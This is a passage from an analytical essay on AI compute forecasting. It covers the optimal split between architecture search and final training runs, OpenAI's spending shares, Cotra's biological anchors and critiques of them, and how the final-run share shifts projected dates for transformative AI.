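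| Cunningham and colleagues, AI | all research effort | about 1 | 50% |

The values for all research effort are too high to use as b, because compute is only one of the inputs. If compute accounted for half of research effort, a return of 1 would imply a b of about 0.5 and a best share of a third. That third would still cover every kind of experiment, not just architecture search.

The estimate of 1 is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year for all methods together. If inputs still triple each year, the return would be between 0.4 and 2.1. *Estimating Idea Production* warns that dividing one growth rate by another in this way probably overstated the returns substantially for chess.

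Another problem is that researchers' compute grew rapidly throughout the period these estimates are based on. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that some of the progress attributed to research may have come from larger training runs, or been possible only because of them. If so, a developer that moved compute from its final training run to search would gain less than the estimates suggest.

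### Reasons to search more

One search can improve many later training runs. If it improves m final runs of equal size, the developer should spend m × b times as much compute on search as on one run. With b = 0.2 and five runs, search would take half the compute in a year that contained the search and only one of the runs. Over all five runs, its share would still be 17 percent. This overstates the best share for search if the developer searches every year, because later experiments would have turned up some of the same findings.

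Better designs can also save compute after training. When developers increase training text in step with model size, training compute grows with the square of the size. A training multiplier of 4 therefore lets a developer reach the same performance with a model half as large, which takes about half as much compute to serve. For small improvements, the percentage saved on serving is half the percentage saved on training, so the best amount of search becomes

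S = b × (T + V/2)

where T is the compute for the final run and V is the compute for serving users. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that developers should spend comparable amounts on training and serving if they can trade one for the other. If V equals T and b is 0.2, search should take 23 percent of the compute for search and training together, up from 17.

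Rare large discoveries can also justify more trials. Suppose one design in 1,000 is ten times as efficient as the baseline and the rest are no better. A developer that tries 100 designs has about a 10 percent chance of including the good one, and one that tries 10,000 is almost certain to include it. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) summarizes a similar result for online product testing from a 2020 paper by Azevedo and colleagues, who show that when a few ideas are far better than the rest, a firm should test many ideas on small samples.

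Searching with small trials works only if a major discovery already looks good at small scale. The transformer fits this condition poorly because its advantage grew with scale. A developer hoping for a similar discovery also needs to run some larger trials.

Limits on training time can also shift compute toward search. Epoch AI finds economic reasons to keep training runs under about nine months. A developer with a fixed set of chips would therefore use at most three quarters of a year's compute on one run, leaving at least a quarter for experiments and other models.

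### Reasons to search less

A developer can sometimes copy ideas instead of finding them. Suppose published work and rivals' models give it the equivalent of F FLOP of search for free. The multiplier is then ((S + F)/S₀)^b, and the best amount of its own search is

S = (b × C − F)/(1 + b)

With b = 0.2 and C = 10^26, free findings worth 10^25 FLOP reduce the best search share from 17 to 8 percent. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP or more, the developer should do no search of its own. This quantifies Denain and Wu's argument about followers. Copying can also discourage the leader from searching, because a discovery that rivals soon adopt improves the leader's models but gives it only a brief advantage.

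The best-of-N formula assumes that the ten-thousandth design is as promising as the first, but people usually try their best ideas early. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) acknowledges that the average quality of each additional idea may fall when a company tests ten times as many. It also reports an industry rule of thumb that most ideas have little effect on an already well-optimized product. If that holds for transformers, σ shrinks as the design improves, and so does the benefit of further search.

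The benefit of a good design may depend on the size of the final run. If the multiplier grows with the final run's compute to the power a, as well as with search to the power b, the best search share falls to b/(1 + a + b). If a and b are both 0.2, that share is 14 percent. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping past a level set by the available training compute. A developer who has reached that level should put extra compute into training.

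Trials are also less useful when many run at once. A developer with twice as many chips can train twice as many designs this week, but it can't use this week's results to choose them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) allows for such losses by raising research effort to a power λ of at most 1. If λ were 0.7, an exponent of 0.2 would fall to 0.14 and the best share to 12 percent. The loss is smaller when the developer has time to run its trials in several rounds.

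### What a 90 percent share would imply

The formula can also be used to infer b from a developer's budget split. If the split is optimal, b equals the search share divided by the final-run share. A 90 percent search share therefore implies a b of 9, so doubling the search would make designs 512 times as efficient.

That isn't credible. If OpenAI's search spending rose 1.8-fold from 2024 to 2025, matching a projection Epoch AI cites for the company's research compute, an exponent of 9 would imply a roughly 200-fold gain in efficiency. The estimates of annual progress cited by Cunningham and colleagues go no higher than tenfold. Even the highest return in *Estimating Idea Production* is 6.9, the top of a very wide interval for programs that solve logic problems.

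OpenAI's final training runs took only about 10 percent of its research compute spending in 2024. The other 90 percent paid for more than architecture search, but that doesn't fully explain why the final runs' share was so small. When several kinds of experiment each have their own exponent, the best spending on each kind is its exponent times the cost of the final runs. For OpenAI's split to be the best one, the exponents for everything outside the final runs would have to add up to about 9. If architecture search received a tenth of that 90 percent, its exponent would be about 0.9, several times the published estimates for compute.

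The bigger mistake is to compare the cost of experiments with only the cost of one year's final runs. Better designs also reduce the cost of serving users, on which OpenAI spent $1.8 billion in 2024. The table adds half of that cost, as in the formula above, and assumes that the same findings save the same amount again the following year.

| Costs that the findings reduce | Total | Implied exponent, all experiments | Implied exponent, architecture search |
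|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs | $0.48 billion | 9.4 | 0.94 |
| Final runs and half of serving | $1.38 billion | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| The same costs over two years | $2.76 billion | 1.6 | 0.16 |

The last row roughly matches the published estimates, but it assumes a tenth for architecture search and findings that stay useful for two years. Some of the $4.5 billion spent outside final runs went to models that OpenAI trained but never released, and excluding that spending would lower the exponents further.

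OpenAI may also have chosen the wrong split. Cunningham and colleagues note that when a firm doesn't minimize its costs, its spending shares reflect only what it believes each input contributes. OpenAI's accounts would look the same if its managers had overestimated the value of experiments.

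## Choosing an anchor that counts the search still to be done

The formula for the best split gives search as a multiple of the final run, so a forecaster needs to estimate the final run before calculating the total. That estimate often comes from a compute anchor, and some anchors already include a search. Adding search to one of those anchors counts the search twice. A forecaster who uses a single lifetime of learning as the anchor and adds no search is assuming that somebody already has the design.

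### What each anchor pays for

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) compares six anchors for transformative AI (TAI). Each predicts a range for the compute TAI would require with 2020 algorithms. The weight in the table is Cotra's probability that the true requirement falls roughly where that anchor predicts.

| Anchor | What it measures | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
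| Lifetime | One brain's processing up to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | One training run with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | One training run with as few parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | One training run with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | One training run with feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
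| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the chance that even evolution's compute would not be enough.

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds (about 32 years), for a total of 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplies this by 1,000, a factor she calls somewhat arbitrary, because AI systems learn less efficiently than people. By her count, GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, trained for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with useful knowledge, such as an intuitive grasp of faces or physics, and researchers might need some trial and error to build that into a model.

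The result is the median of 10^27 FLOP. She then rules out values below 10^23 FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, and gives less probability to values up to 10^27, because companies could already have afforded such runs and would probably have done them if they worked. This raises the median to about 10^28.

Even with the factor of 1,000, the lifetime anchor leaves out nearly all the work of finding the design.

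The neural network anchors use a formula for a single training run:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience, which Cotra puts at 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. H is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed for each useful piece of feedback. D is the number of such pieces. The model has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, and D grows with that number. If the horizon is a year, one piece of feedback takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The long-horizon median of 10^38 FLOP is therefore enough for about 3 × 10^14 pieces, or one per parameter. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the same amount of computation would be enough for a million times as many.

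This formula has no term for trial models. Cotra asks how much training compute would be enough if researchers had about two to five years to work on the problem, so the anchor assumes that they supply the design and covers only the compute for one training run. But those researchers would also need compute for experiments. If the experiments used nine times as much as the final run, about the ratio in OpenAI's 2024 spending, including them would raise the short-horizon median from 10^31 to 10^32 FLOP. That is a large increase for a developer but small compared with the seven orders of magnitude between the short and long horizons.

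The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation and the long horizon but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that code for large brains, and that researchers might find a similarly compact description. Cotra doubts that they could do so quickly. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so by the same reasoning a model a tenth the size of a mouse's brain that learns new video games in an hour should take only 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train. That would have cost about $2.25 million in 2020, and researchers had by then tried to build such systems without success.

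### How evolution comes to 10^41 FLOP

Cotra's evolution anchor multiplies the time since the first neurons by the computation going on in all nervous systems at once. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. For the second factor she takes nematodes, tiny worms that are among the most numerous animals. About 10^21 of them are alive at any time, and each performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s:

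10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

About seven billion people were alive when she wrote. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, they performed about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s in total, nearly as much as the worms. But the human population was far smaller for most of history, so she uses the worms to represent the average ancestor.

This anchor includes the compute for both search and learning, because every animal's life tested a genome and was also a period of learning. It assumes that developers can do no better than rerun natural selection, starting from a randomly connected net of a few dozen cells. Cotra thinks there is about a 90 percent chance that this much compute or less would be enough.

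Dividing evolution's total by one unadjusted lifetime gives

10^41 / 10^24 = 10^17

Most of the animals in the sum had tiny brains, so evolution did not search by running 10^17 human lifetimes, and the total does not imply that a developer who has to find a brain-like design must train 10^17 brain-sized models. If each worm lives for 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, one worm's life takes 10^10 FLOP, and the total is enough for 10^31 such lives. Each of these trials takes less compute than a human lifetime by a factor of 10^14.

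Only a small share of evolution's compute went to large brains. If a million ancestors with human-sized brains had been alive at every moment of the past 10 million years, together they would have performed about 3 × 10^35 FLOP. That equals 3 × 10^11 human lifetimes of compute but only three millionths of the evolution anchor. Most of evolution's search therefore consisted of small trials, like those of a developer who screens designs at 150 million parameters. The 10^17 is a ratio of total compute and doesn't measure how many full-size runs a search needs.

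### Carey's reason for leaving evolution out

Carey compared the largest training runs with three milestones. The first is the compute needed to simulate a brain for 18 years. His median estimate for this simulation was 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousand times Cotra's figure for the computation a brain performs. The second is based on AlphaGo Zero, which played 2.5 million games before it became superhuman. A person playing one game an hour would need almost 300 years to play that many. The third is the evolution of the brain.

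| Milestone | FLOP at Carey's median | FLOP at 10^16 FLOP/s per brain |
|---|---|---|
| 18 years of one brain | 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 300 years of one brain | 9 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Evolution of nervous systems | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 | – |

The evolution range comes from *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2012 paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. They start from 10^19 insects, each with as many neurons as a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24 neurons, and multiply by ten to account for other animals. The range is the compute needed to simulate those 10^25 neurons for a billion years at 1 to 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. Its low end is only about three times Cotra's figure, even though the two estimates count different animals.

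Carey guesses that human-level AI will be easier to build than the evolution milestone implies, because under that milestone the computer has to discover the algorithm. He thinks human designers will more likely provide most of the algorithm, using no compute or very little compared with simulating evolution.

The second half of that sentence is much easier to defend than the first. A search that took a million human lifetimes of compute, or 10^30 FLOP, would be tiny compared to evolution's 10^41 FLOP, but it would still make the lifetime milestone a million times too low. Evolution can therefore greatly overestimate the compute that search needs, even if the true amount is not zero.

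Carey also says that an AI given 18 years of brain-sized computation would match an 18-year-old only if it had similar data, a similarly efficient learning algorithm and similar built-in knowledge. A search would have to supply the algorithm and the knowledge.

*On AI and Compute* (2019) agrees with him that the requirement lies around the 18-year and 300-year milestones, but puts both milestones lower. It argues that the relevant measure is the useful computation a brain does, not the compute needed to simulate one in detail, and it prefers figures of about 10^13 to 10^16 FLOP/s. It expects that once developers pass these milestones, they will have plenty of hardware and be "left waiting on algorithmic advances". It therefore treats the remaining search as a delay and assigns it no compute.

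*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) cites an Epoch AI estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than the lower version of the 18-year milestone, yet GPT-4 was not transformative in Cotra's sense. We would expect this result if developers had as much compute as a brain uses during childhood but lacked the brain's design. We would also expect it if the brain performs more than 10^16 FLOP/s, so the result is only weak evidence that the design was missing.

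### The argument that lifetime milestones are too low

Critics have replied in online discussion of Carey's milestones that they leave out the expensive part. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. One lifetime of learning is enough for a person because evolution has already supplied a brain that learns well.
2. Developers do not yet have a design that learns as well.
3. To find one, they have to train trial models.
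4. In machine learning, this search usually takes more compute than the final run.
5. A forecast that pays for one lifetime therefore leaves out most of the compute.

The premise about inherited structure is Zador's view of animal behavior. Even those who expect people to write the learning algorithm by hand accept that a newborn brain already has one. The claim that developers lack a comparable design was easy to support in 2020, when GPT-3 needed about 100 human lifetimes of reading. But Cotra suggests that models of the time may have learned slowly because they were smaller than a mouse's brain, and that larger ones might learn new skills faster with much the same design.

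It is hard to deny that search needs trial models, but human insight can reduce how many. The weakest claim is the one about how much compute search takes relative to training. Experiments of all kinds cost more than final runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, but nobody knows how much of that money went to architecture search. The early automated searches took over a thousand times as much compute as training the model they produced, while several recent ones took one to six times as much. If search took nine times as much compute as training, the total requirement would be ten times larger than for training alone. These figures support adding roughly one order of magnitude for search, far less than the 17 that separate the lifetime and evolution estimates.

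But those measured searches looked for improvements to designs that already worked. If transformative AI needs a new kind of learning system, they are a poor guide to how much search finding it would take. The critics' argument is strongest in that case, and there is little data to test it.

### Two ways to match biology with machine learning

The disagreement also depends on what a training run corresponds to in biology. Byrnes compares it to one lifetime. Under Cotra's long-horizon and genome anchors, a training run does part of what evolution did, because it has to produce the ability to learn new skills quickly.

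| Biology | If a training run is like a lifetime | If a training run is like evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Architecture, learning rule and settings | Trained parameters |
| One lifetime | One training run | One long episode of experience within the run |
| Evolution | Trying out different designs | One training run |
| Where the search appears in the cost | In the number of runs | Inside the run |

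If a training run is like a lifetime, a forecaster should multiply the lifetime figure by the number of runs it takes to find a good design. If a run is more like evolution, its compute estimate already includes much of that search. Multiplying the long-horizon anchor by evolution's 10^17 lifetimes would therefore count the same search twice.

Today's language models don't fit neatly into either column. Training sets their parameters, as in the left column, but the finished model can also learn a new task from a few examples in its input, which is a small version of the learning in the right column. A forecaster can use either comparison, as long as all the numbers come from the same one.

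### Guesses at the number of full runs

People who compare a training run to a lifetime have given very different estimates of how many runs the search will take. One guess is 10 to 100, on the grounds that developers can tune a design with small studies and careful diagnosis and so need few attempts at full size. Another scenario has a million complete models that fall short, each giving a little information about where to look next. The search in that scenario covers the parts of a network, how they connect, and systems of several networks working together.

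| Full-size runs | Total at 10^24 FLOP per run | Total at 10^27 FLOP per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^24 | 10^27 |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^28 |
| 100 | 10^26 | 10^29 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^30 | 10^33 |

Nobody has derived either number from data. The guess of 10 to 100 is closer to how developers work, because they rarely repeat their largest runs. The figure of a million is better read as a warning that the space of designs might be very large. The people who raise it concede that almost any design with the right basic parts might work with enough compute.

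The figure of a million also assumes that every trial is full size. If trials at 1 percent of full size rank designs well enough, a million of them take as much compute as 10,000 full runs. At 0.01 percent, they take as much as 100. The size of a useful trial matters as much as the number of trials, so the choice of anchor depends partly on whether results from small models predict results from large ones.

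Cotra's factor of 1,000 also overlaps with these guesses, since one of her reasons for it is the trial and error needed to build in what babies are born with. A forecaster who starts from 10^27 and multiplies by 100 for search has probably counted some of that work twice. Starting from 10^24 avoids the overlap, but it requires the search to find a design that learns as efficiently as a person.

### Why developers should need less than evolution

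The main argument for a lower figure is that researchers have foresight. They can look at why a model failed and try something related, whereas natural selection works on random changes. They also start with working designs. Cotra points out that machine learning has made real progress on object recognition and motor control with vastly less compute than it took to evolve those abilities. By the logic of the evolution anchor, AlphaStar's training was equivalent to less than a second of evolutionary history, so AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same point with GPT-4, whose training would be equivalent to about two seconds.

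This comparison shows that evolution's total compute is a poor guide to how much compute any one ability requires. It is less convincing for general learning, whose compute requirements the long-horizon, genome and evolution anchors all try to estimate. In a passage Carey quotes, Shulman and Bostrom write that the argument from evolution depends on the gains from clever search, and that developers might need gains of as much as thirty orders of magnitude.

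Cotra adds that nature's populations were wasteful. The number of worms depends on how many the soil and sea can feed, and nothing adjusted it to save computation. A developer who could get the same result with a thousandth of the population would need only 10^38 FLOP. The saving could be smaller, though, because a smaller population produces fewer mutations and might need more generations. The total also includes animals outside the human lineage. Human ancestors have been vertebrates for most of the past 600 million years, but the calculation counts worms throughout that period.

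Her other example is the noise in natural selection. An animal with a slightly better brain can still die in a flood, so survival is an unreliable score, and a developer could design much cleaner tests. The best-of-N model from the previous section can be used to estimate how many fewer trials a search with cleaner tests could need. If the correlation between a trial's score and the design's true quality is 0.5, the best of 10,000 trials is about 2.2 times as efficient as an average design. If the correlation is 0.9, about 40 trials are enough to do as well, which is about 250 times fewer.

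Cotra nevertheless left the center of her evolution estimate at 10^41 FLOP. She treated the possible savings as roughly offsetting what she had left out, such as the evolution of the precursors of neurons. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the critics whom Ahuja and Schmidt review, instead cut the anchor's weight to 3 percent because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient.

### Why evolution might have cost more than 10^41 FLOP

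The evolution anchor counts only the computation done by nervous systems. To rerun evolution, a developer would also have to simulate a world for the animals to live in. Ahuja and Schmidt collect several estimates of that extra computation. The forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested the computer game Minecraft and a model of Earth's atmosphere as examples of simulated worlds. Running the hardware for either for a billion years would take between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible beside the anchor's 10^41 FLOP.

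How much compute a realistic world adds depends on whether its detail scales with Earth's surface area or with the number of worms. Suppose the developer doubles the total by using another 10^25 FLOP per simulated second for the environment. Spread over Earth's surface, that gives every 10-by-10-meter square about four times the computing power Minecraft needs. Divided among 10^21 worms, it gives each one only 10^4 FLOP/s. If simulating each worm's surroundings took 10^11 FLOP/s, the total would rise to 10^48 FLOP.

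Simulating everything in atomic detail leads to absurdly large compute estimates. The blogger Meandering Moose took 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplied by a million for other life and the environment, assumed one FLOP per atom per second, and got 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt object that one FLOP is probably far too little for an atom, that the factor of a million seems arbitrary, and that arguably not all of those atoms mattered to the development of intelligence.

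Another approach, by the forecaster Ege Erdil, starts from energy. He divided the 4 × 10^24 joules that Earth receives each year by the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. After large deductions for inefficiency and for energy unrelated to evolution, he got 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the energy efficiency of a human brain and arrived at an upper bound of 6 × 10^40 FLOP, a little below Cotra's figure. But a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on about 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, so a billion years of Earth's energy would support 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Getting down to 6 × 10^40 requires assuming that only about one part in three million of that energy went into computation. That may be true, but relying on it makes the result an estimate rather than an upper bound.

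Jennifer Lin, another critic in their review, argues that the anchor should also reflect the number of designs evolution could choose from. Brains have much more complicated connections than artificial networks, and their structure changes during life. She suggests estimating how much compute various search methods would need to find a human brain in that space. The upper limit would be the compute needed to check every design. Nobody has made this estimate, and the size of a space is a poor guide to how much compute it takes to search. A space with a thousand choices and ten options for each contains 10^1000 designs. Zoph and Le's space held about 10^27 designs of 15 layers, and they found a good one after 12,800 trials.

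### Observer selection

Shulman and Bostrom raised a different problem. Observers like us exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so we would see a success in our own past even if evolution had failed on nearly every other planet. That one success is therefore poor evidence that rerunning evolution would produce intelligence again.

Erdil estimated the size of this effect with a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which intelligent life has to get through several "hard steps", each unlikely to happen while a planet is habitable. In Hanson's median scenario, one planet in 10^20 produces a civilization that spreads through space. A developer could make up for those odds by lengthening one run instead of simulating 10^20 planets, because in the simplest version of such a model, the chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available. With six steps, the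 run would have to be about 2,000 times as long, and with three steps, about 5 million times.

Erdil concludes that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would put the evolution anchor between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP. He also gives a reason to make no correction. Hard steps should be spread fairly evenly over Earth's history, so the last one probably happened about 300 million years ago. If the abilities behind general intelligence all evolved in the past 10 million years, they were probably not among the hard steps.

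For most forecasts, the correction matters less than its size suggests, because Cotra gives the evolution anchor only 10 percent of the weight and developers do not plan to rerun evolution. But it is important to anyone who uses 10^41 FLOP as a safe upper limit. The correction does not affect the lifetime anchor's figure, which measures a brain that already exists.

### The objection to the whole method

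Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejects biological anchors altogether. In Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, he argues that progress comes from paradigm changes such as the LSTM and the transformer, and that the system that transforms the world will run on ideas nobody has yet. On this view, estimating how much compute today's algorithms would need is like asking how much compute would make ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, as good as GPT-3. He expects new ideas to bring advanced AI much sooner than the anchors suggest. Lin agrees that a better paradigm may be necessary but thinks finding one could take much more than 30 years.

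Defenders of the anchors reply that hardware sets the pace of progress. They argue that researchers find good algorithms fairly soon after they have enough compute to use them, so new paradigms continue the trend rather than interrupt it. The transformer gives each side some support. It took very little compute to invent, which suggests that the idea was the scarce part, but it would have been far less useful without the growth in compute.

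If Yudkowsky is right, adding FLOP for search does not fix the anchors, because the missing insight may take almost no compute and an unpredictable number of years. His objection also applies to the lifetime anchor, which depends on a design that does not exist yet. Ahuja and Schmidt share some of his doubt about whether FLOP is a sensible unit for evolution. They note that published estimates of the brain's computation range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and all six anchors depend on that number. This uncertainty is much larger than the effect of allowing 10 or 100 runs for search.

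### Could one very large search find a decisive design?

So far the developer has paid for search gradually. Some people worry that a company could instead spend $1 billion on a single automated search and find a design that, once trained, is far more capable than anything before it.

The main argument against this is that somebody would try a $100 million search first. The larger search can test ten times as many designs, or designs ten times as large, and neither change should turn a poor result into a decisive one. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 100 designs scores 0.990 on average and the best of 1,000 scores 0.999. With the bell curve from the previous section and a correlation of 0.9, going from 1,000 to 10,000 trials makes the best design about 25 percent more efficient. The smaller search should also find a design that is nearly decisive, because more designs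 come close to any given standard than meet it.

Fragility also matters, because most automated searches work by making small changes to good designs. If a decisive design stops working when any small part of it changes, its neighbors look no better than other designs and nothing guides the search toward it. If it doesn't depend on every detail, its neighbors are nearly as good, and developers will see progress before they reach it.

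Those who take the possibility seriously answer that the smaller search may never have examined the same designs. The company might try the $1 billion search on a new kind of design, or the search might take a path that no earlier one took. Searches that proceed by small steps can also get stuck on a design that is nearly good enough but that no further small step improves. And if only one design in 10^10 is decisive, a search of a million designs has a one in 10,000 chance of including one and a search ten times larger has a one in 1,000 chance, so a success would come without warning.

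The skeptics have the stronger case, because their opponents show only that a jump is possible, and the published searches have found modest improvements at every size. A surprise would most plausibly come from a search with larger trials than any before, because some designs show their advantage only at scale. But even the transformer, whose lead over the LSTM grew with scale, was already ahead in small trials. A forecaster can reasonably leave a small probability for a sudden discovery. After such a discovery, the requirement would drop to the compute for one training run, because nobody would have to repeat the search.

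### Matching the anchor to the assumption

A forecaster can combine all this in one formula. If T is the compute for one run of the right design and r is the compute for the search still to be done, as a multiple of T, then

requirement = T × (1 + r)

The anchor and the assumption about search have to fit together, as in this table.

| What the forecaster assumes | Figure to start from (FLOP) | What to add for search |
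|---|---|---|
| Developers already have a design that learns as well as a child | Lifetime: 10^24 | Nothing |
| Developers have a workable design that learns less efficiently | Adjusted lifetime: 10^27, or short or medium horizon: 10^31 to 3 × 10^34 | Nothing |
| Developers will find such a design after some years of experiments | The same figures | r × T |
| The training run itself has to produce the ability to learn | Genome: 3 × 10^33, or long horizon: 10^38 | Only the trials needed to set up that run |
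| Developers can do no better than natural selection | Evolution: 10^41 | Nothing, because the figure already includes search |

The third row describes AI development today, in which developers have working designs and keep running experiments to improve them. The spending figures suggest that r is at most about 9 if all of OpenAI's experiments in 2024 count as search, and at most about 0.9 if only a tenth of them do. The requirement is then roughly two to ten times the compute of a single run. A forecaster who wants a larger allowance is assuming that today's designs are the wrong kind, and should say how many trials it will take to find a better kind and how large each trial has to be.

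## Converting a split and an anchor into a date

Turning a compute requirement into a date takes five steps:

1. Fix R, the compute that one training run needs with the algorithms of a stated year.
2. Project P, the total research compute a developer can afford in each future year.
3. Multiply P by f, the final-run share, to get the compute left for training.
4. Multiply by A, the compute multiplier that better algorithms have added since the stated year.
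5. Find the first year in which f × P × A reaches R.

Anthropic's recent spending illustrates steps 2 and 3. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, the company spends almost $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. In the first half of the year, about two thirds went to research and internal use, which would be $26 billion a year at the new pace. Anthropic doesn't publish the share that goes to final runs, but if it is a tenth, roughly OpenAI's share in 2024, final runs get $2.6 billion a year. At $120 million to $560 million per 10^26 FLOP, this buys between 5 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The inputs are rough, but the result is the right order of magnitude, since the largest known training run in mid-2026, that of xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI.

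The share has to be in the same unit as the total, either dollars or FLOP.

### The delay from a given share

Suppose that P × A grows by G orders of magnitude a year and that f stays constant. Let P₀ and A₀ be today's values. The crossing comes after t years, when

f × P₀ × A₀ × 10^(G × t) = R

Taking logarithms and solving for t gives

t = log10(R / (P₀ × A₀)) / G + log10(1/f) / G

The first term is the wait if the whole budget went into the final run. The second is the delay caused by everything else the developer does with its compute:

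delay = log10(1/f) / G

With a share of 10 percent, log10(1/f) is 1. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, G is 0.65 and the delay is about 1.5 years. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, G is 1.03 and the delay is just under one year.

| Final-run share | Delay at 2.5-fold growth | Delay at 4.5-fold growth | Delay at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
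| 25% | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| 10% | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 years |
| 1% | 5.0 years | 3.1 years | 1.9 years |

The delay is small because the date depends on the logarithm of the share. OpenAI's final runs took 9.6 percent of its research compute measured by spending and perhaps 18 percent measured by FLOP, but the difference moves the date by only five months at 4.5-fold annual growth. A constant share also delays the crossing by a fixed amount without slowing the growth.

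Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 49 percent a year. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2-fold annual growth, which is close to the fivefold estimate. Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth, measured in logarithms.

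### Ten orders of magnitude

Cotra's median is 10^31 FLOP for a short-horizon network and 10^41 for evolution. Crossing the ten orders of magnitude between them would take 15 years at 4.5-fold annual growth and a little under ten at 10.7-fold. That is much longer than a delay of 1 or 1.5 years, but it sounds manageable.

Compute can't keep growing fivefold a year for ten orders of magnitude, because nobody could pay for the final run. At the rental prices above, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP costs between $600 million and $2.8 billion. Growth of ten orders of magnitude would take about 14 years at that rate. If the cost started at $1.3 billion and grew 3.5-fold a year over that time, the final run would cost more than 600 times what the world produces in a year.

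So spending growth has to slow long before then. Suppose it continues until a single run costs 1 percent of US output, about $300 billion, and spending then grows with the economy at 3 percent a year. Spending reaches that limit after 4.3 years, when training compute has grown by three orders of magnitude. From then on, chips improve by 49 percent a year and budgets grow by 3 percent, so compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, or 0.19 orders of magnitude. The remaining seven orders of magnitude take 37 years, and the whole gap takes about 42.

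The delay from the split also grows. At 1.5-fold growth, a final-run share of 10 percent adds 5.4 years instead of 1.4. Better algorithms would shorten all of these waits, but they probably would not keep improving at today's pace once the money for experiments stopped growing.

Growth could slow sooner for at least two reasons. The first is chip supply. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so if the largest run grows fivefold a year, it uses a rapidly rising share of the world's new chips, which can't continue for long. Epoch AI expects that once the leading companies hold a much larger share of the world's AI compute, their growth will depend more closely on total chip production. The second is that some of the growth has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year and will reach the economic limit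 of about nine months around 2027. After that, unless developers add extra chips to compensate, fivefold growth falls to about 3.6-fold.

Guesses about spending growth have changed a lot. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* started from $380 million in 2025, assumed growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude (about 1.6-fold) a year, and projected that the most expensive run would pass $233 billion in 2040, with a 90 percent interval from 2033 to 2062. At the current growth of 3.5-fold a year, spending would rise from $380 million to $233 billion in about five years.

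### Subtracting experiments twice

A forecaster who extrapolates the size of past final runs does not need steps 2 and 3. The fivefold trend tracks the size of such runs. In an earlier analysis from 2024, Epoch AI estimated the training compute of individual published models and fitted a line through the estimates. For notable models of all kinds, it found that training compute grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 3.7 to 4.6. The data do not include experiments, and any compute that developers used on trial models had already reduced the size of the runs that Epoch AI recorded.

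Multiplying such a trend by the final-run share therefore subtracts the compute used for experiments a second time. For example, GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, and fivefold annual growth gives 3 × 10^25 by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25. A forecaster who multiplied the trend by a share of 10 percent would have predicted 3 × 10^24, almost seven times too low, and would have expected a run of GPT-4's size more than a year later than it happened.

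A forecaster makes the same mistake by multiplying the compute requirement by ten to cover experiments and then comparing the result with the trend in compute for final training runs.

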